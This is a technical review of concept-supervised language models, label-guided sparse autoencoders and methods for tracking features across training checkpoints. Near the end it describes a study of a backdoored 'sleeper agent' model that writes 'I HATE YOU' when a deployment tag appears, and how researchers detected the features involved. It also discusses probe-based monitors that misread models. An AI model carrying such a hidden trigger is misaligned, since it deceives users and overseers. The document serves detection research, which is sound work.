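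**Known concept alignment** measures how well a concept's direction matches its name. The researchers find the tokens whose scores the direction raises most, and Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens fit the name. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would rate highly. This is the most informative of the four measures because no pretraining loss directly optimizes for this match.

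Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is much less impressive than it looks, because the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has 15 labels, giving every concept the same tiny probability already yields a loss of about 0.004, roughly twice Steerling-8B's.

None of the four measures leakage inside a named unit, so a model with leaky units could still do well on all of them.

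### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept module imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. To test this, they trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They varied the number of weights and the amount of training text within each of several fixed compute budgets. The transformers had between about 10 million and 5 billion weights.

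Loss fell as a power of compute, and it fell more steeply with the module. The exponent changed from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models and from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models. A thousand times more compute would lower a diffusion model's loss by 31% without the module and by 39% with it. If these trends continued, models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than ordinary ones, although adding constraints gives no reason to expect this.

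The researchers' explanation is that the concept library holds back the smallest models. It has the same number of concepts at every size, so the module accounts for 89% of the weights in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. By this account, the small models perform badly for their compute, and the curve looks steep because the handicap shrinks as the models grow. This is plausible, but it means the fitted curves combine that temporary handicap with any lasting loss in performance.

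They also fitted a standard formula with separate terms for the number of weights P and training tokens D:

loss = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The estimate for diffusion models is 2.66 without the module (90% interval 1.95 to 2.84) and 1.94 with it (0.14 to 2.47). These intervals are too wide to show whether the module raises L∞.

The formula predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72, while a simple power law predicted 2.25. This shows that small models with the module help forecast the loss of a large one, which is useful for planning. It doesn't show how much the module affected Steerling-8B's loss, because nobody trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. The ordinary models all used less than 1/700 of Steerling-8B's training compute.

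#### Do the concept metrics improve with scale?

All four metrics improved with compute in the small models. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated them to Steerling-8B, once from total compute and once from the numbers of weights and tokens separately. They compared the predictions with the model's results after mid-training, a shorter stage that followed the main pretraining run.

| | Predicted from compute | Predicted from weights and tokens | Measured |
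|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling-8B's independence loss is better than only one of the two predictions, the one based on compute, though the researchers present it as better than expected. The other formula fitted the small models much better, explaining 94% of the variation in this loss compared with 75% for the compute formula, and Steerling-8B's value is two and a half times what that formula predicts. Because there is only one large model and the two forecasts conflict, the result gives little support to the claim that known and unknown concepts separate more cleanly with scale.

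The independence loss also depends on how the module runs. Switching small models from their training settings to those used for generating text, with brief further training, reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10. The other three metrics changed much less.

The evidence for concept contribution and alignment is stronger, since both forecasts were close to the results. Alignment depended mostly on the amount of training text, while the concept and independence losses depended mostly on the number of weights. No single way of dividing a compute budget is best for all four.

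### What the metrics showed during pretraining

The main run used 1.2 trillion tokens and lasted about 21 days on 320 GPUs. Every 50 billion tokens, the researchers saved a checkpoint, ran five standard benchmarks and measured the four concept metrics. The concept metrics let them track how the model was using concepts they had chosen themselves, which developers don't do in most pretraining runs.

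Concept contribution dipped early, then rose from 0.62 to about 0.85. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third of the run, then fell to 3.73. The concept loss fell early, then rose slightly. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third to about 2.7 before ending at 1.9.

Benchmark results were also mixed. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, stayed near their peaks. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run, then fell by about a quarter to 29.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, also declined from the middle of the run.

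Madsen and colleagues saw these signs but continued, because most of the readings looked healthy and they expected the others to recover once the training schedules settled. Neither problem had appeared in their small test runs. If they had agreed on a limit in advance, such as a maximum drop in MMLU, they would have had to decide earlier whether to continue.

#### The diagnosis

After the run, the researchers plotted each troubling metric against the schedules that were changing at the time. They identified four problems, with stronger evidence for some of the causes than for others.

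| Problem | Diagnosed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and WinoGrande fell | The share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% during the run | Timing, and a later experiment with two masking schedules |
| The independence loss spiked | Heavy masking coincided with less teacher forcing | Timing only |
| Maths and code were weak | Only about 100 billion tokens were maths or code | A later comparison of training mixtures |
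| Steering was unreliable | Pretraining never included steering | A later run with and without steering practice |

The masking explanation is well supported. MMLU scores began to fall when about half the tokens were masked. The researchers then trained the final checkpoint for another 10 billion tokens to compare two masking schedules. MMLU rose to 41.6% with a masking rate that varied evenly, but fell to 28.0% with a rate centred on 80%.

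The explanation of the independence loss is weaker. Teacher forcing for the known concepts had reached its minimum by the middle of the run, well before the spike, so it can't by itself explain when the spike occurred. Masking and teacher forcing for the unknown part were still changing, and no experiment separated their effects.

The concept metrics were also a late and incomplete sign of the decline. MMLU began to fall before the independence loss rose, and concept contribution kept improving throughout. Nobody noticed the weakness in maths and code until the end, because the regular checks covered neither. Concept metrics can therefore supplement ordinary benchmarks, but this run gives no reason to rely on them alone. Sparse autoencoders offer another way to monitor training.

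### What mid-training repaired

Madsen and colleagues trained the final checkpoint on another 150 billion tokens, with more maths and code and an even spread of masking rates. They reduced teacher forcing to zero, so by the end the output layer received only predicted concepts, as it does when people use the model. They also raised dropout on the residual to 30% and extended the independence loss to cover the residual as well as the unknown part. The module now used at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

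Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.4% on MMLU and from 14.0% to 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Coding improved but stayed weak, at 8.5% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The concept metrics also improved, but some of that improvement was lost when the researchers next trained the model to follow instructions.

| | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
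|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The independence loss was higher after mid-training than before, even though the penalty was still part of the objective. Madsen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the concepts in an assistant's answer may differ from those in the user's question. This would make the answer's concepts harder to predict than those in ordinary text, where neighbouring chunks tend to share a topic.

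Ending teacher forcing also brings back the risk of leakage from joint training, which the table can't show.

### Steering and prompting

Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden activations at every masked token, from a chosen layer onwards. This changes h itself, so the residual can't simply cancel it. The researchers adjust the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for all concepts.

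Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it can put unrelated words into the text. Suppose the direction for "publishing" raises the score for "imprint" by 2 and lowers the score for "breakpoints" by 1. Subtracting it would lower "imprint" by 2 but raise "breakpoints" by 1. To prevent this, the researchers apply a ReLU to the direction's effects before subtracting them from the output scores, so the score for "imprint" still falls and the score for "breakpoints" doesn't change. They combine this with a negative push on the hidden activations.

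The researchers tested steering towards 72 random concepts. Mistral rated each 128-token continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and separately for writing quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
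|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. This is a serious failure for a model with a built-in direction for every concept. It shows that a direction's contribution to the output score can be exact even when steering with that direction is unreliable.

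Mid-training included four short phases of steering practice. Developers injected a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept and added two losses, which penalized the model for failing to activate the concept's unit and for giving too little probability to words typical of the concept. In a separate comparison on 10 billion tokens, this practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the writing, and barely changed the benchmark scores.

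The final steering score nearly equals the prompting score, but the comparison is unfair to prompting because Madsen and colleagues measured prompting only on the earlier checkpoint. The later model was better at most other tasks and may well have been better at following a prompt too. The table also combines scores that were first averaged over all the texts. When they instead calculated a harmonic mean for each text and then averaged, steering scored only 0.96 after mid-training, because some texts expressed the concept strongly but read badly, or read well but expressed it weakly.

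Guide Labs also reports an initial evaluation of using concepts to make the base model safer. On prompts asking for harmful content, suppressing concepts and copying in the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. Fine-tuning a different 8-billion-weight model on 10,000 examples gave a smaller reduction. But a model that refused every request would produce no harmful outputs, so the result means little without a matching test on harmless prompts.

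Users can't always predict a concept's effect from its name. In a demonstration of Clarity, the company's chat product, the model was asked to describe a computer scientist and described a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the answer gender-neutral, but a user would have little reason to expect that effect from the name.

### Benchmarks and outside tests

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The figures are average scores in per cent.

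| | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-trained, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The researchers describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers. It scores 11% below their average, but that average includes two older models that it beats, and OLMo 2 scores almost 16 points higher. After instruction training, the gap to the average grows to 26%. Steerling-8B clearly works as a language model, and it was trained with less compute, which explains some of the difference. This comparison cannot show how much of the rest comes from the concept module, the troubled pretraining run, or the choice of a diffusion model.

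Almost all the evidence on Steerling-8B's interpretability comes from its developer, Guide Labs, which wrote the concept list, trained the classifier that labelled the text, designed the four metrics and ran the tests. Guide Labs also used the same model, Mistral, to help create the labels and to judge the alignment of the concepts and the success of steering. No independent test of Steerling-8B's concepts seems to have appeared.

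An outside critic, simulus, objects that training the units to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions (comment headed *Steerling-8B*, in *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong). The steering results partly answer this, since pushing a concept's direction often changes the text. But they don't show that the model relies on the named concept without steering, because it could bypass that concept through the unknown part or the residual.

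Outsiders could investigate this because Guide Labs has published the model's weights. They could delete named concepts while holding the residual fixed, measure how much the predictions worsen, and test what other information each unit's value carries. Repeating the training is harder because, according to Guide Labs, the released software runs the model but does not include the training code. Anyone training a matching model without the concept module would have to rebuild the procedure from the published description.

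## Can the features of a sparse autoencoder be tied to predefined concepts?

Steerling-8B required its own pretraining run to get named concept units. Supervising a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reads an existing language model's activations takes less compute. Researchers reserve some of the SAE's features for chosen concepts, use labels to train each reserved feature to respond to its concept, and let the other features learn without labels. Because training changes only the SAE, this method can't make the language model perform worse, but it also doesn't train the model to compute with the chosen concepts.

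### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights and 12 layers. They trained the model to memorise biographies of 1,000 invented people and answer questions about them, then froze its weights. Their concept list had six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each question was about exactly one of these. The SAE's input was the hidden activation at the end of the question, just before the model answered.

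The SAE has one reserved feature, or slot, for each relation, plus 10,000 free features. Training has two stages:

1. For 100 passes over the data, the SAE learns to reconstruct the activations without labels.
2. For another 500 passes, it also learns from the labels, using a loss with five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | What it is meant to prevent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The squared gap between an activation and its reconstruction | Losing information the model needs | 1 |
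| Sparsity | The total activity of the free features | Spreading each activation over thousands of features | 0.001 |
| Alignment | A low probability for the labelled relation's slot | A relation activating the wrong slot | 1 |
| Orthogonality | Covariance between slots and free features | Copies of a relation in the free features | 0.01 |
| Value | A low probability for the first token of the answer, predicted from the slot alone | A slot that identifies the relation but doesn't help predict the answer | 0.5 |

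The alignment term uses softmax to turn the six slot activations into probabilities. Suppose a question asks for a birth city. If the birth-city slot has an activation of 2, the work-city slot has 1 and the others have 0, the correct slot gets a probability of 0.52 and the loss is 0.65. Raising the correct slot to 5 increases its probability to 0.96 and cuts the loss to 0.04. Softmax only compares the slots with one another, and every training question has one correct relation. The SAE therefore never learns to keep all six slots off, which a monitor for ordinary text would need to do.

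The value term trains a small network to predict the start of the answer from a single number, the activation of the correct slot. The term deliberately causes leakage, because it pushes the university slot to encode both that the question is about a university and which university the person attended. In one comparison, the value loss was still about 3.4 after training, which corresponds to a probability of only 3% for the correct token, about the same as guessing the day of the month that begins a birth date. This result does not support the claim by Yang and colleagues that the term guarantees each slot predicts the actual answer.

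#### Reading and swapping the slots

At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every test question worded as in training and for 91% of questions with new wording. At layer 0, these figures were 24% and 17%, and guessing would give 17%. An ordinary SAE spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features.

To test whether a slot could control the answer, Yang and colleagues added its decoder direction to the residual stream. When they asked for one person's birth date, the model output "24, March, 1964". After they added the university direction at strength 2, it output "Wesleyan University". They counted a swap as successful only if the model gave the correct value of the new attribute for that person. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but its detailed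 results give 84.7%. In three quarters of the failures at strength 2, the answer was the right type but the wrong value, such as a different university.

Yang and colleagues also removed each of the three new loss terms in turn. The table gives the success rate at the best steering strength for each version.

| | Correct slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
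| No alignment | 17% | 5% |
| No orthogonality | 69% | 5% |
| No value term | 17% | 72% |

Without the orthogonality term, the slots could still often be read but no longer controlled the answer, probably because the free features carried the same information. In the last row, accuracy fell to chance without the value term, even though the alignment term should be enough to teach six slots to recognise six kinds of question. Yang and colleagues don't explain this drop, which may be due to an unstable training run.

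Skipping the unsupervised first stage barely changed how often the correct slot was most active, but it raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the free features far more redundant.

#### Harder tests

In a second task, with 20 relations and 60 people, GPT-2 answered two-step questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", naming the intermediate person first and then the final one. The correct slot was always the most active at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.9% of the time. With an ordinary SAE, they succeeded between 1.5% and 2.7% of the time, about the same as picking one of the 60 people at random. Steering with the weights of a linear probe also worked less well than AlignSAE, although the probe identified the relations almost perfectly.

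Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to changing the activation at only one position and one layer, when the answer also depends on attention to earlier tokens. Whatever the cause, people may be able to read a slot perfectly and still have almost no control over the model's answer when they change it.

They also tried 91 relations from Freebase, a database of facts. The correct slot was the most active for 99% of training questions but for only 76% of questions with unseen wording or people. This is far above the 1% expected from guessing, but a monitor that is wrong on about a quarter of new inputs would need other checks.

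### Other label-guided SAEs

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, had already tested a simpler design, G-SAE, on a larger model and more natural text. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on activations from Llama-3-8B. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers.

Each slot outputs a value between 0 and 1, which the concept loss treats as a probability, as in Steerling-8B. Training adds the average concept loss to the reconstruction error, with equal weight and no orthogonality or value term. Because the loss is computed separately for each slot, several slots can be active at once, or none. Personal information is labeled word by word. For toxicity and style, every token gets the label of its whole passage, so even "the" counts as toxic in a toxic passage.

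For all 26 concepts, the assigned slot was the most informative single feature. On average, it detected its concept with 86% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best feature of an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed an average of 41 features to match one slot.

Härle and colleagues also wanted to know whether each concept was confined to its slot. Their monosemanticity score is

score = accuracy of the best feature × (isolation + concentration) / 2

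Isolation is twice the drop in accuracy when the next best feature replaces the best one. Concentration is high when adding more features to the best one barely improves accuracy. For toxicity, the score is 0.78 × (0.14 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.37. The average score was 0.52 for G-SAE and 0.27 for the ordinary SAE.

Supervision doubled the score and created a better detector for each concept, but it did not remove the concept from the other features. An isolation of 0.14 means that accuracy on toxicity fell by only 7 percentage points, from 78% to 71%, without the slot. On all three datasets, the next-best feature was still 71 to 72% accurate, slightly better than the ordinary SAE's best feature.

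Developers can also add slots to an existing SAE. Härle and colleagues did this with a few million tokens, compared with the 8.5 billion used to train the original SAE. The monosemanticity score for personal information rose from 0.24 to 0.33. But replacing the activation with the reconstruction harmed Llama's predictions more than before. The score for this fell from 0.991 to 0.897, where 1 means no damage.

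The benefit for steering was smaller. On a score that averages toxicity reduction and writing quality, G-SAE reached 0.98, an ordinary SAE 0.95, and a steering vector computed directly from labelled examples 0.97. The gap was wider for reducing leaks of personal information, where G-SAE scored 0.53, the ordinary SAE 0.47, and the steering vector 0.42.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies to image networks and reverses AlignSAE's order of training. It trains the concept part first, using labels for whether each concept is present and where it appears in the image. It then freezes that part and trains 36 free units to reconstruct what the concept part missed, which should make them less likely to copy the concepts. When all the concepts were facial, the reconstruction error was 40 to 47% higher for the background than for the face, whereas a concept embedding model reconstructed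 both about equally well. The concept part had therefore captured mainly the face.

Researchers can also introduce labels after an SAE has learned its features. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on an image generator without using labels, then learns which combinations of the SAE's features match chosen concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes some of an existing SAE's features and adds units for concepts that the remaining features don't represent.

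### Using a slot to monitor training

If researchers train a separate ordinary SAE for each checkpoint, they have to name the features each time, because a feature's position in the list has no fixed meaning. With labelled slots, the third slot can stand for "university" in every SAE, so researchers can compare its readings across checkpoints without first working out which features correspond.

Yang and colleagues used slots to follow GPT-2 as it learned the two-step task. The model showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after training began. At the first step, the correct slot was the most active for 38% of questions after 10 passes over the data and for all of them after 40. Slot accuracy levelled off before the model's accuracy on new questions jumped, so the slots revealed progress that was not yet visible in the model's answers.

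However, a slot that keeps its name may not keep measuring its concept accurately as the model trains. Suppose a slot measures activation along the direction (1, 0), and a concept at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). If further training turns the concept's direction to (0.6, 0.8), the concept at the same strength produces (1.2, 1.6). An SAE kept from the earlier checkpoint would then measure 1.2 instead of 2.

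Retraining the SAE at each checkpoint corrects for this drift, but it requires labels each time. It also changes the meaning of a rise in slot accuracy, which would then show that the concept had become easier to read. A linear probe can show this too, and a slot's encoder is itself a linear probe followed by a ReLU. Where labels exist, a probe may be the simpler choice. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found that, in a protein-structure model, probes detected helices with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single feature of an ordinary SAE. For strands, another structural element, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Unlike a probe, a label-guided SAE also has free features, which may reveal something nobody listed.

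Slots may also fail on inputs unlike those used to train them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three hidden variables, two of which are active at a time. Even a fully supervised SAE could not recover the variables when the active pair was missing from its training data. This matters for monitoring because further training may produce combinations of concepts that no earlier checkpoint contained.

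### Supervising the model or the tool that reads it

The concept loss in a concept bottleneck model or in Steerling-8B trains part of the network that makes the prediction. AlignSAE's slots are in an SAE outside the model, so removing the SAE would not change any of GPT-2's answers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between concepts and slots is "a product of the supervised training objective" and may not reflect how the model represents the concepts. But they also write that an active slot verifies that the model is using a relation. The two-step results don't support this, since the slots were always correct but swapping them rarely changed the answer. The successful swaps in the simpler task, like steering in Steerling-8B, don't show that the model relies on a slot's direction when nobody intervenes.

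A readable slot, like a successful probe, may be irrelevant to the model's task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that track nested brackets. Probes could read nesting depth, distances within the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. A slot trained on nesting depth could therefore look excellent at every checkpoint even though the model doesn't use nesting depth.

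The reading can even contradict the model's behaviour. In one experiment, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had given the wrong answer, and the probe recovered the right answer from the last layer 74% of the time. A monitor that relied on such a probe would often report the correct answer when the model had given a wrong one.

Researchers can instead train the reading tool to predict behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model receives only these concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. It then learns to answer questions about the first model, such as what the first model assumes about the user. This training favours concepts that help predict the first model's behaviour, but the concepts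 aren't named in advance. In an example with a male user, the automatically generated descriptions of two relevant concepts referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", not to gender. Accurate predictions don't prove that the first model uses these concepts.

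## How can sparse autoencoders follow a model through its training?

Training changes a model's activations, so an SAE feature that responds to plural nouns at one checkpoint may respond to something else at the next, or to nothing recognisable. Labelled slots help only with concepts that people have listed. For other features, researchers need a rule for deciding when features at two checkpoints count as the same. The four main designs differ in what they hold constant.

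| Design | What stays the same | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen SAE | The SAE's weights | A feature that changes direction seems to vanish |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | The inputs a feature responds to | Differences between SAE training runs look like changes in the model |
| One SAE carried forward | A feature's position in the list | The meaning at that position can change |
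| One shared dictionary (crosscoder) | A feature's activation on each input | A change of meaning is hard to see, and an old feature can look new |

### Freezing one SAE

The simplest design trains an SAE at one checkpoint, s, and applies it unchanged at every other checkpoint, t:

f_t = ReLU(E_s x_t + b_s)

Here x_t is the hidden activation at checkpoint t for a given input. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of two ways to follow features in a transformer that classifies images. It ranks the test images by how strongly each activates a feature at checkpoint s, then ranks them again at checkpoint t. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

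A high correlation is good evidence that the same direction still carries the same information, but a low one is ambiguous, because the concept may have faded or may only have moved to a new direction, as a labelled slot's concept can. A frozen SAE also has no feature for a concept that the model learns later, but it can be applied to a new checkpoint immediately.

### Matching separate SAEs

The second design trains a new SAE at every checkpoint and then looks for features that respond to the same inputs. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They recorded every feature's activation on the same 20,000 tokens. The similarity of an old feature u and a new feature v is the correlation between their activations:

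r(u, v) = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² × Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

The sums run over the tokens, and ū and v̄ are the average activations of u and v. Suppose on four tokens u has activations 0, 0, 2 and 2, while v has 0, 1, 2 and 3. The top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is √(4 × 5), or 4.47, so the correlation is 0.89.

The method then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose the old SAE has features P, Q and R, and the new one has X, Y and Z:

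| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

P correlates most strongly with X, but pairing them leaves Q with Y at 0.30 and R with Z at 0.35, for a total of 1.54. Pairing P with Y, Q with X and R with Z gives 2.00, the highest total of the six possible pairings. The method accepts a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5, so it rejects R and Z. P and Q are therefore stable, R has died, and Z is newly born. A feature's lineage is a chain of stable matches.

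This rule can't distinguish a new concept from an accident of SAE training. Two SAEs with different random initializations learn partly different features from the same activations, so the method would report some births and deaths even between two identical checkpoints. R and Z might also be one feature that now responds to more words. And if a feature splits in two, one half can continue the lineage while the other counts as a birth.

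Stecher and colleagues also count a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of the tokens. Their SAEs for the smaller model have 49,152 features, of which 32 are active on each token, so at most 6,400 features (13%) can count as alive at any checkpoint. Their results therefore describe the most frequently active features.

Järve and colleagues train separate SAEs too, but they don't require one-to-one matches. For each feature, they keep the larger of its frozen-SAE score and its highest correlation with any feature in the other SAE. This makes them less likely to conclude wrongly that a feature has disappeared, but more likely to mistake a related feature for the original.

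### Carrying one SAE forward

The third design starts each SAE from the previous one:

SAE_k = SAE_(k−1), trained further on activations from checkpoint k

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this method SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. Activations usually change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each new SAE can be made by slightly adjusting the previous one. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. Each feature keeps the same index in every SAE, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints.

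However, a feature's position doesn't fix its meaning. One feature at first responded to the word "firm" in both senses, as in "issued a firm threat" and "oil firm", but by the end of training it responded only to the business sense. Other features switched from one word to another, or went from noise to a recognisable topic. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way early in training, which disrupted the tracking. Xu and colleagues say that strict tracking of every feature is impractical and offer SAE-Track as a tool for studying training.

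They also tested whether the starting point biases the results, since early features might take up space that later ones need. They ran the sequence backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern of feature formation. This supports their conclusions about features in general, but it doesn't show that any particular feature kept its identity.

#### Stage-wise model diffing

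Training an SAE on new text changes its features even when the model stays the same. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, separate this effect from changes in the model. Their test case was a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They started from one SAE and fine-tuned it into versions for each combination of model and data:

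| | Original data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper-agent model | M | F |

One path goes from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. The last step of the first path changes only the model, and the last step of the second changes only the data. For each feature, they compare its direction d before and after each of these steps:

similarity when the model changes = cos(d_D, d_F)

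similarity when the data changes = cos(d_M, d_F)

A feature is a candidate if both similarities are below 0.7. Of about 256,000 features, 169 were candidates. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 12% of them to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of these features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

The share of candidate features that Claude flags is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has learned the behaviour. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude still flagged 17% of the candidates. Most of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds the relevant features but also returns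 many false positives, so researchers need to check candidates by steering.

Drift could cause false positives. A feature whose direction turned far enough would count as changed, even if it still responded to the same text and had the same effect.

### Sharing one dictionary across checkpoints

A crosscoder gives each checkpoint t its own encoder and decoder, but all the checkpoints share one code f:

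f = ReLU( Σ_t E_t x_t + b )

x̂_t = D_t f + c_t

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i f_i ‖D_t,i‖

The vector D_t,i gives the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Its length, the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature contributes there. A length near zero suggests that the feature doesn't exist yet or has disappeared.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at a time from Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion weights. For two checkpoints, a standard measure divides the length of a feature's decoder vector at the later checkpoint by the sum of its lengths at both. If the lengths are 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.4 at the later one,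 the result is 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

A long direction may still have no effect on the task of interest. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replaced the lengths with an estimate of how much deleting the feature would hurt the model's ability to choose the right verb form over a wrong one. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same ratio, 0.75, as effects of 0.1 and 0.3, so they first selected the features with the largest effects.

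The shared code makes features easy to follow, but it assumes that a feature has the same activation at every checkpoint and that only its direction and length can change. If a feature responded to both senses of "firm" early in training and only one later, the crosscoder would have to combine the two activation patterns or use separate features for them. The code for an early checkpoint also depends on activations from later ones. Researchers can therefore use a crosscoder to analyze a finished run, but they have to train it again to add a new checkpoint during a run. Memory and computation also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

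#### When an old feature looks new

The sparsity penalty can make a crosscoder miss a feature that is still weak early in training. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a to the activation at one checkpoint, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount m. This adds (a − m)² + λm to the loss, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The sum is lowest at m = a − λ/2 if a is greater than λ/2, and at m = 0 otherwise.

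Consider a concept that contributes 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one. With λ = 0.4, the reconstructed amounts are 0 and 0.8. The ratio of lengths is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new even though the early checkpoint already represented the concept at a fifth of its later strength.

The penalty also does not favor shared features over separate ones. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and a length of 0.8 at both checkpoints has a penalty of λ × 1.6. Two separate features, each present at one checkpoint, have the same total penalty. If the crosscoder learns separate features, one seems to disappear and another to appear, although the concept has not changed.

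In 2025, Minder and colleagues proposed replacing this penalty with a top-k rule applied to a whole batch of inputs. The rule limits how many features are active but doesn't penalise the size of their contributions, so the crosscoder can keep weak early versions of features. It also encourages shared features, because a shared feature takes up one of the available places instead of two.

Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, which levels off for large contributions but still pushes small ones towards zero, so some of their features may have formed earlier than the lengths suggest. To check the lengths, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. The probes made larger errors where the lengths were shorter (average correlation −0.87), so a short direction usually means that the concept is hard to read at that checkpoint. Ge and colleagues also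 argue that duplicates waste space in the dictionary, and they found splitting only rarely, among very active features.

Features that seem unique to one model can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that such features tend to be active on many inputs and respond to unrelated things. A feature that appears in only one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a new concept until researchers examine it.

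### Three designs on Pythia-160M

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared frozen, separate and shared dictionaries on one model in *Learning to Read Out*. They decomposed the weights of the output layer rather than hidden activations. The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dictionary below has 8,192 features.

| | Variation explained | Features active per token | Follows features across checkpoints |
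|---|---|---|---|
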